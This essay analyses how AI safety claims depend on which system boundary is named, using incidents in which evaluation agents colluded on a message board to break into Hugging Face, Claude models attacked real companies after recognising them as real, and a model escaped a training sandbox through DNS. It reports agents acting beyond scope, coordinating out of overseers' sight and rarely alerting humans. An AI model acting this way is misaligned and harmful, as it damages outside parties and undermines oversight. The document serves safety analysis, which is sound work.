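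As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to defeat. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated.

The two accounts differ on the purpose of the attack. OpenAI says the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' records. When it had to choose one primary motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

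The disagreement is mostly about emphasis. METR's version better fits the fact that many agents were already sure their tasks had no proper solution. But the investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. They also relied for much of the analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

### The model and the single agent

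If the system is defined as a single model call, the transcripts are good evidence of what the model recognised. In one transcript, the model acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ignorance of the rules therefore doesn't explain its behaviour well. But the call didn't break into anything by itself. The scaffold had to run the model's commands, and the prompt already contained the failed task and the messages from "peers".

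The model's training explains more of the agents' behaviour. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. When OpenAI reviewed the training, it found that the model had sometimes earned rewards by exploiting parts of its environment that it was not supposed to use. This probing had become more common during one training run, and serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply.

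OpenAI had also removed an earlier message board. After agents overloaded the package service in early July, OpenAI switched to a clean copy on July 6, which erased their messages. By July 8, agents had built a new board. The rebuilding is hard to explain by the software around the model alone.

Still, the harness mattered too. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the harness and system prompt from a commercial product. (OpenAI names ChatGPT's harness in one passage and Codex's in another, so even here the boundary is a little unclear.)

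A single agent, meaning the model in a loop with its own task, budget and record of earlier steps, easily meets the four conditions from the first section. For example, one agent set up a program to send information about the scorer to the board after the agent's run ended. It then estimated that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of being useful and perhaps a 20% chance of ruining its result, and deleted the program. The agent changed course because of the likely consequences, which meets Kenton and colleagues' criterion.

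The agents also made different choices. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to e-mail the owner of a private dataset as social engineering. Such restraint was rare. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

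In one passage, OpenAI attributes the main chain of the break-in to a single instance of the research model. METR's timeline suggests this is too narrow, because one agent found the credentials and a way to read files from a Hugging Face server, another reproduced the method and shared it, and a third was the first to run its own commands there.

### Was the group an agent?

OpenAI also calls the incident the first known case of an "automated agent collective" attacking somebody without authorisation. Despite the name, the collective may not itself have been an agent.

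The group had no clear boundary. An agent joined by finding the board, and some also communicated through other channels. Messages outlasted the agents that wrote them. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI research model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package service. An observer could not have worked out which agents belonged to the group from a list of agents or the name of a model.

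The case for treating the group as a source of actions is stronger. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot see how the scorer handles the submission. On the board, agents about to finish left programs behind to report what happened, and other agents used the results. Wijk and colleagues think that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached some of these milestones alone.

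Some agents also put the group's project ahead of their own tasks. A few agreed to experiments that would almost certainly make them fail, and one wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective." This is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score. But many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by looking at a calculated flag, so they had little to lose. A trained habit of helping other agents could explain the rest. The group's goal may just be a convenient description of what hundreds of similar agents each wanted.

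The group adapted, though not very reliably. Agents developed rules for holding or vetoing risky actions and for deciding who controlled a shared file. When one agent's run ended permanently after an experiment, others posted warnings on the board against repeating it. But one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes before it went ahead, and agents sometimes overwrote each other's work. Activity against Hugging Face fell after the attack revealed nothing useful about the scorer, as one would expect of a group seeking that information. But the group's main coordinators stopped running at about the same time, so it is impossible to say how much of the fall was a response to the results.

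Under Abel and colleagues' conditions, the group was probably an agent for a few days, in the loose way that a crowd of volunteers with a few organisers can be. OpenAI goes further, saying the collective "successfully completed its objectives". That is true if the objective was to get into Hugging Face. If it was to find a general way of fooling the scorer, the agents had not succeeded by 13 July, the end of the period METR examined.

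### The test environment and the company

The test environment chose nothing, but it made the attack much more likely. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one,

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Agents with a larger reasoning budget were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI had given some agents a far larger budget than its products allow, to measure the most its models could do.

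OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. This reasonably describes the week in July, but it fits less well with OpenAI's own finding that agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May, and that training had reinforced the habit.

The company is the widest of the five boundaries, and it contains the only people who could have cancelled the test. An internal team noticed both the message board and forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the outage in early July, OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7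 July, although the leaders responsible for incidents still did not understand why the message board mattered. OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly.

An account limited to what the agents did leaves out several decisions by people, though none of those decisions suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. There is also the least independent evidence about these decisions, because OpenAI and the investigators agreed to exclude the company's safeguards and its handling of the incident from METR's work. Most of the previous paragraph therefore relies on OpenAI's own account.

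OpenAI (2026) announced the break-in on 21 July as a "security incident during model evaluation". By late August, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company had concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. The later description locates the failure in the model as well as its surroundings, and is less flattering to OpenAI.

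### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment. Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", though it grants that the distinction is not sharp. Meta similarly attributed an incident of its own to a misconfiguration by its testing partner.

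Much of Anthropic's explanation is right. The exercise instructed Claude to break into another machine, and realistic targets are normal in such exercises. If Claude believed the prompt, it had some reason to treat a real server as part of the exercise. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, writes that the models "broke out" of an isolated environment. On Anthropic's account, they didn't need to break out, because the connection was already open. Closing it would have prevented the harm.

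But the same kind of mistake affected three models, and they did not all respond in the same way.

| Model | What it did | What it did once the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a real company's data | Recognised that the system was real and continued, in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation |
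| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The open connection explains how the models reached real companies, but not why Opus 4.7 kept going after it recognised one. Anthropic says the models that continued did so because they assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but it reports this reasoning in only two of the four Opus runs. Mythos 5 treated a calendar date in 2026 as evidence that its environment was fake. Anthropic admits that this model went further than was ideal, whatever it believed, and plans more training.

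Anthropic points out that the three scenarios were different, so the table is not a controlled comparison. The newest model may simply have had clearer evidence.

In another incident, the agents had internet access by design rather than through a misconfigured network. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of the runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, but these counts do not show how often each model acted this way. The software developer Simon Willison thought the result was entirely unsurprising, because the Institute had also disabled the developers' cyber filters. He is right that the setup made harm likely, but it only permitted the attacks, which the Institute had not asked for.

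According to The Decoder, the questions METR had proposed that an investigation of such incidents should answer include whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its causes. Investigators could not answer either question just by knowing that a partner left a connection open.

### What a test of one agent can miss

Before July, a developer might have tested the research model one agent at a time and found that it rarely obtained a password it shouldn't have. That result would not have shown how often this would happen with 1,200 agents and a message board.

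As an invented example, let each agent have a 0.1% chance of finding a usable password. If 1,200 agents work separately, an average of 1.2 of them will find one. If they share a board, a single discovery is enough for everyone. The chance of at least one discovery, assuming that the agents search independently, is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%,

so the average number of agents with a password rises to about 840. A tester who runs a single agent 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing no discovery at all.

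The real difference may be larger or smaller, since agents with similar weights tend to search in similar places. Sharing also changes what agents try to do. An isolated agent could not give "peers doing it" as a reason, so a test of isolated agents would probably underestimate both how many are able to join an attack and how many do.

Claims of isolation have a similar problem. OpenAI's agents ran in separate containers with no direct internet connection, but the containers shared a service that agents could use to reach each other and, eventually, the internet. Until early July, many agents also used the same credentials for that service. The Hugging Face passwords were on public web pages, outside OpenAI's network. A claim that agents are isolated therefore has to cover the network, the shared services and any credentials the agents can reach. Securing the model's weights does little to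 support it.

### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated attack

UK AISI has also tested for this kind of behaviour in simulations. On 28 September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in these simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches a victim by tampering with software the victim relies on.

The Institute states that its finding covers the model in a simulated setting. The finding does not show how often the released product attacks real targets, because OpenAI's products have filters against dangerous cyber work and customers run them with their own instructions, tools and permissions. OpenAI's experiment with the production harness used a different test, so it does not show that the harness would make such attacks a hundred times rarer. An attack requires both skill and willingness, so some of the increase over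 earlier models may come from Astra being more capable.

OpenAI, however, says that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In one OpenAI simulation with 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour and Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

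Both results can be correct. A model may behave better than its predecessor across tens of thousands of tasks and still behave worse when it has an opportunity for a particular attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Socket also notes that Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, but fewer overall. A customer running Astra on a computer with saved passwords should probably care more about that category than about the total.

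## Which boundary each kind of safety claim should state

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that most questions about whether an AI is safe have no answer until someone specifies how people will use it. The paper is mainly about misuse, and its clearest example is phishing. A phishing e-mail can look like any other work e-mail, with a deadline and a link. The harm is on the linked page, which the model has no access to. To make the model refuse every phishing request, its developer would have to make it refuse to write e-mails.

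Narayanan and Kapoor think the same is true of biological weapons, because most of what a terrorist would ask concerns synthetic biology in general. A propagandist could use even a model that never wrote anything false, by asking for accurate news summaries and adding the misleading context himself. They therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model. E-mail scanners, for example, can catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it.

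Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (May 2024), says that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They also listed intimate images made without consent, until a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. They still think developers can reasonably block all such images, because refusing harmless requests does much less harm here than it would for e-mail. So where to put a safeguard depends partly on how much legitimate use the developer is willing to lose, which is close to O'Keefe's position.

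Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against claims that a model will help good users and refuse bad ones, since the model often lacks the information to distinguish them. It is much weaker against claims that a model lacks a capability. If a model cannot write working malware in any scaffold, it doesn't matter that it cannot determine the user's intent.

O'Keefe is right about where developers can usefully intervene, but the resulting safety claim may need to cover more of the system than the part the developer changed. For example, removing virology papers from the training data changes only the model. The finished product might still help somebody make a virus if it can search the web for the same papers.

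### How safety cases divide a system

Engineers in other industries have long had to make claims about complicated systems, often using a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case therefore has to name the system and the context.

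In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) propose six steps for advanced AI. A company that runs thousands of copies of the e-mail assistant from the first section would do the following.

1. Describe everything it wants to deploy and where. This includes the models, the ordinary software and people such as the staff who review suspicious messages.
2. List the outcomes it has to prevent, such as the assistant sending customers' passwords to a stranger.
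3. Justify its assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders cannot steal the weights.
4. Divide the whole into smaller parts, such as one assistant together with the filter that checks its output.
5. Show that each part is unlikely to cause any of the listed outcomes by itself.
6. Show that the parts are also unlikely to cause them by interacting.

The last step is easy to skip. A safety case for OpenAI's July tests that stopped at step 5 might have been right about each agent and still left out the message board where the agents planned the Hugging Face attack.

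Clymer and colleagues compare the arguments available at step 5 to reasons a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), may be in jail (control) or may simply not steal (trustworthiness). Checking inability means examining the robber, but checking control also means examining the walls and the guards. In a fourth kind of argument, deference, a trusted AI adviser says the diamond is safe.

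*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) connects this work to older engineering practice. It calls the study of a general model's abilities "upstream" safety and the study of a product in use "downstream" safety. The same humanoid robot needs a limit on its force in a care home, where it touches frail people, and a reliable off switch in a factory, where maintenance staff are most at risk.

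One proposal is a modular safety case, in which the argument about the general model supports the argument about the product. A product's engineers would learn from tests of the model how it tends to fail, then work out the consequences for their product. For example, if a model does worse when its surroundings differ from its training data, the maker of a self-driving car could ask whether French and German road signs differ enough to cause an accident.

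### Seven claims and their boundaries

In the table below, the smallest boundary is the narrowest one that contains everything the claim depends on. A writer can draw a wider boundary but will then have more to test.

| Claim | Smallest boundary | Assumptions to state | Change that makes the claim lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do a task | The model with the best scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning that likely users could add | Testers came close to its best performance, and a margin covers later improvements | An enhancement that uses up the margin |
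| A component is not an agent, by design | The component and its training process | Training never rewarded the effects of its outputs | New training that does reward them |
| The model will not deceive users or exceed its instructions | One trained version, in the harness and settings tested | Real tasks resemble the tests, and the model behaves the same when it recognises a test | More training, longer tasks, another harness, or contact with other agents |
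| The system cannot escape, or people can stop it | The deployed system, everything it can reach, and the staff who answer alerts | The weights are secure, the known routes out are closed, and staff respond in time | A new route or permission, or a more capable model |
| Safeguards prevent misuse | The deployed system, including its filters and account checks | Attackers cannot get the weights, and are no better than the testers at evading the filters | Stolen or published weights, or a new way round the filters |
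| The product belongs in a certain legal risk class | Whatever the law tells authorities to assess | The intended purpose, the country and the date | A new purpose or connection, or an amended law |
| A company is or is not responsible for some harm | The human-AI system, with every company that shaped what it did | Who controlled what, and which law applies | New evidence, or for future harm a transfer of control |

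An **inability** claim also has to cover other people's scaffolds. Clymer and colleagues propose fine-tuning the model on human demonstrations of the task, since a model that still fails afterwards probably lacks the ability. They also propose testing it on easier versions of the task to estimate how far it is from succeeding with a better scaffold. For example, a model that can exploit a software flaw only when someone points it out is still some way from running a cyberattack alone.

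The forum post *AI as systems not just models* compares a model to a car's engine. An engineer can measure an engine's power on a test bench, but can't say how fast it will go without knowing which car it will be in. In December 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable AI models may become before developers must demonstrate adequate safeguards. It wanted to base these limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. Perplexity is closer to the engine's power than to the car's speed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that it misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so the other evaluations would have to detect them.

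**Non-agency by design.** LawZero's claim that its Predictor has no goals needs a boundary that includes the Predictor and its training. If the claim is that a product containing the Predictor is not an agent, the boundary needs to include the whole deployed system.

**Dispositions.** A model's tendencies can change between versions that share most of their training. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, according to reporting quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The newer model was less honest about what it had done and more likely to continue without permission. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model again for later releases, so a claim that "GPT-6 models ask before they act" would cover versions that behave quite differently.

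The length of a task matters too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running work. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways the earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

Even if real tasks do resemble the tests, rare failures can escape notice. If 10,000 independent test conversations contain no failure, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. Ten million conversations with customers could then contain as many as

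10,000,000 × 3 / 10,000 = 3,000 failures.

A developer can honestly report that it saw no failures, but "the model does not do this" is a much stronger claim. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that developers will rely more on arguments about dispositions as models become too capable for arguments from inability or control. If so, more safety claims will be of this stronger kind, which is harder to support with evidence.

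**Containment and oversight.** On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI used a mistake in the settings for DNS, the internet's address directory, to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. An accurate description of the model's sandbox alone could have left out this route. OpenAI's later guidelines recommend testing the security of every service a model could touch during training, including stores of saved web pages, as The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

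People belong inside this boundary as well. OpenAI says its "Control Room" can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That figure does not include the time it takes to notice a problem. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On those targets, a dangerous run could continue for about an hour before the 35 seconds began. A reader who saw only the 35-second figure would badly misjudge how quickly OpenAI could respond.

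A containment claim may no longer hold for a more capable model, even if the container hasn't changed. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's monitoring rule already covered training and evaluation with tools for its strongest models. OpenAI extended the rule to every use of Astra with tools after deciding on 7 August that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

The claim may also depend on two safeguards failing independently. Suppose an agent tries something dangerous in 1 task out of 1,000, and a monitor misses 1 attempt in 100. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous attempt gets through in 1 task out of 100,000. But if the monitor uses the same model as the agent and overlooks the same things, the rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. McDermid and colleagues call this a common-mode failure, and they think arguments based on deferring to an AI adviser are especially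 prone to it.

**Misuse.** A claim about refusals need only cover the model, but a claim that customers cannot use a product for phishing must also cover its filters and the company's checks on accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an investigator who can see an account's hundreds of requests is much more likely to recognise a criminal than a model that judges one request at a time. A claim that the product won't increase phishing in general would need an even wider boundary, including the e-mail scanners that protect potential victims.

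**Legal class and responsibility.** A company cannot choose the boundary for a legal classification, because authorities may, for example, assess connected modules together. The boundary for a claim about responsibility has to include everyone who delegated the task, wrote the instructions or set the permissions. Leaving out a company could clear it of responsibility before anyone has examined what it did.

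### What current rules require

Only the row on legal risk class describes a boundary that the law imposes. The other rows are recommendations. The EU AI Act and the laws of California, New York and Illinois require documents and reports, but none appears to require a company to state its boundary whenever it tells the public that a product is safe or is not an agent.

Some required documents come close to stating a boundary and an expiry condition. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers models that meet the Californian and EU definitions and that OpenAI has deployed externally, as well as some internal deployments, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. Under EU rules, OpenAI considers at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for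 enterprises*. OpenAI must revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

Safety cases for training are still voluntary. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that structured safety documents "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and says it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

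The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not deployment. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI said so, which means the company was honest about how narrow the boundary is. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the other stages. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring. As the model gets more access, alignment and controls on the surrounding system become more important. OpenAI requires a safety review before each new stage, which makes sense because a model that was safe inside a sealed network may not be safe with access to an employee's files.

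Under the September guidelines, discovering a flaw that might invalidate the safety case should also trigger a plan to pause all affected runs, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Another team member looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a report, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

### Signs that a boundary is strategic

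Suppose a bank is considering the e-mail assistant, and the vendor writes that "our AI cannot send e-mail". The bank's security officer will naturally take "our AI" to mean the product, while the vendor's engineer may have meant the model. An unstated boundary is the most common warning sign and the weakest evidence of strategy, since people often leave things out by accident. It can still mislead a careful reader, because she cannot tell from the sentence whether the engineer means the same thing she does.

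A boundary that changes with the audience is more suspicious. The vendor might promise an assistant that clears the inbox overnight in its brochure, but describe a drafting tool in its letter to the bank's insurer. Each reader sees one document and has no reason to look for the other. Amazon's descriptions of Kiro before and after the outage differed in a similar way. But readers often have different questions, and a company may need to describe a product differently to each. OpenAI (2026), for instance, has one framework for its legal obligations and another that includes practices going beyond them, and it explains how the two are related. It is harder to excuse giving two people incompatible answers to the same question.

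A vendor may also leave out a part it controls. It could report that the model refused all 500 phishing requests in a test, without mentioning the product's "always approve" button, which lets the assistant send messages that nobody has read. The security officer would probably assume that anything missing from the report was irrelevant or somebody else's responsibility. The vendor may never have seen a customer's home-made scaffold, so leaving that out is more understandable, but it could easily have tested its own button.

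The hardest sign to detect is a boundary that stops just where the evidence turns unfavourable. The vendor might test 1, 10 and 100 copies of the assistant in one office and find that only the group of 100 starts forwarding confidential mail. A report on "offices with up to 10 assistants" would be true, but the bank would probably assume that 10 was a practical limit on testing, not the largest number that gave a good result. An auditor could find out by asking for a list of all tests, including unpublished ones.

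Sometimes a developer has no bad result to hide because nobody has looked for one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers have little reason to build the most powerful attack they can around their own models. If the attack works and the developer has no remedy, the developer has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a model people can use for hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have outside groups lead such tests, though they warn that those groups' funders can have interests too.

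They also suggest that the view that safety is a property of models has remained popular because it is convenient. If it were true, companies could decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and would be liable only when its guarantees failed.

Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators read the developer's safety case alongside a "risk case," in which independent experts argue that the system is dangerous. The experts could point out that a safety case ignores the approval button or the hundredth assistant without having to establish whether the omission was deliberate. OpenAI's internal report by another team member has a similar purpose, but its author works for the same company as the people who want to train the model.

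### "Our model is not an agent", written out in full

A complete version of the claim needs a boundary, a criterion of agency, the configurations tested, the assumptions and an expiry date. With invented figures, the vendor of the e-mail assistant could write:

> Version 3 of the assistant, as sold since 1 November 2026, does not send or delete mail unless the user has approved that particular action. This is all we mean by "not an agent". The assistant still plans its own steps and changes the plan when a search fails. We ran 6,000 tasks with the default settings and 1,000 with every optional tool switched on, and found no unapproved action. The same model sent mail by itself in 83% of tasks when we removed the approval check. We assume that our server enforces the check, that no other program gives the assistant access to the mailbox, and that users read what they approve. The claim lapses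 if we change the model, add a tool or allow approval in advance. It expires on 1 May 2027 unless we repeat the tests.

The new version is about the deployed system, whereas the original sentence was about the model. The original would be true of practically every bare language model, so the bank learned nothing about this product from it.

The criterion is also much narrower than most definitions of agency. By Kenton and colleagues' standard, an assistant that changes its plan when a search fails may well be an agent, and the vendor largely admits this. The vendor could delete the sentence containing "not an agent" and the bank would still have all the information it needs.

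The 83% may be the most useful number in the paragraph, even though it looks bad for the vendor, because it shows that the safety comes from the approval check and not from the model's own behavior. The bank therefore knows which part to protect. Ordinary code enforces the check, so an auditor would probably learn more by reading that code than by running another 7,000 tasks.

The weakest assumption is that users read what they approve. The bank could test this by occasionally inserting a harmless but obviously wrong draft and counting how many employees approve it. If most do, the claim about approval would still be true, but the approval step would give the bank very little protection.

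The six-month limit on the claim is somewhat arbitrary. Clymer and colleagues similarly tie a safety case to a limited "deployment window" and propose that regulators reassess the system before extending the window. They also propose that auditors watch for changes in the meantime and withdraw approval if the case no longer holds, since someone could find a new way to trick the assistant the day after the tests.

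### Objections to stating so much

A vendor might answer that the possible combinations are endless. With 10 scaffolds and 20 tools that a customer can switch on or off, there are already

10 × 2²⁰ ≈ 10.5 million

configurations. Nobody will test them all, and listing those that somebody did test may not help a customer who uses a different one.

McDermid and colleagues describe how difficult it is to assess an electric car motor without knowing which car it will go in. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel, use one motor for the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels. In their experience, analysing every possible arrangement is more complex than analysing an actual design.

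The best reply is to make the claim conditional on named assumptions. The vendor could write that the assistant cannot send files outside the company as long as it has no tool or other connection that reaches an outside server. That claim covers millions of configurations without a separate test of each, because none of them has such a connection. Somebody still has to check that the condition holds. OpenAI's agents seemed to have no direct route to the internet until they found one through a shared service, so a bank would need to check more than the list of tools.

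Conditions can also be alternatives. Clymer and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind one of Anthropic's security standards roughly as follows: an AI system is likely to be safe if it cannot replicate by itself, or if its weights are secure and the company adequately monitors what it does on the server. The first condition concerns the model in any scaffold, and the second concerns the deployed system. If a better scaffold later lets the model replicate, the developer can no longer cite the first condition but can still rely on the second.

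A second objection is that suppliers can't foresee how people will use a general model. This is a good reason not to make unconditional promises. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes the developer of a frontier system responsible for explaining why the system is safe enough, and does not count companies that build products on it as developers. The developer's explanation cannot include facts that only those companies know.

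The developer can say what it tested and what it assumed, and leave the customer to check whether the assumptions hold. If a developer says it tested its model only on conversations of up to an hour, a company that runs it for a week will know it needs new evidence, even if the developer didn't predict such a long run. This leaves some of the work to smaller companies, which may lack the skill to do it. Developers could help by choosing conditions that a customer can check, such as a maximum running time. A condition that the model's inputs must "resemble the test distribution" would be much less useful to a customer such as a supermarket.

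The cost of disclosure is a more serious objection. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring would add about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security. Such evidence is expensive to gather, but a company that already has it can state its boundary in a paragraph. Repeating the tests adds to the cost, especially since developers now improve some models without a major training run. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company has built automated evaluations partly to keep up with such changes. A vendor that can't afford frequent tests can set an earlier expiry date for its claim or narrow the claim's scope.

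Publishing every detail of a safety claim could help attackers by showing them which routes out of a sandbox a company has tested. The public version can state the boundary, the main assumptions and the expiry date, while auditors get the rest. OpenAI's guidelines would likewise give auditors enough access to check a safety case, according to 卜.

Companies may be more worried about the legal risk. A vendor that publishes five assumptions gives a future plaintiff five things to investigate, while a competitor that merely calls its product safe gives them almost none. As long as customers treat the two statements as equally good, vendors will have a reason to prefer the vague one. Banks, insurers and public agencies could change this by refusing to count a safety claim as evidence unless it specifies which system it covers and when it expires.
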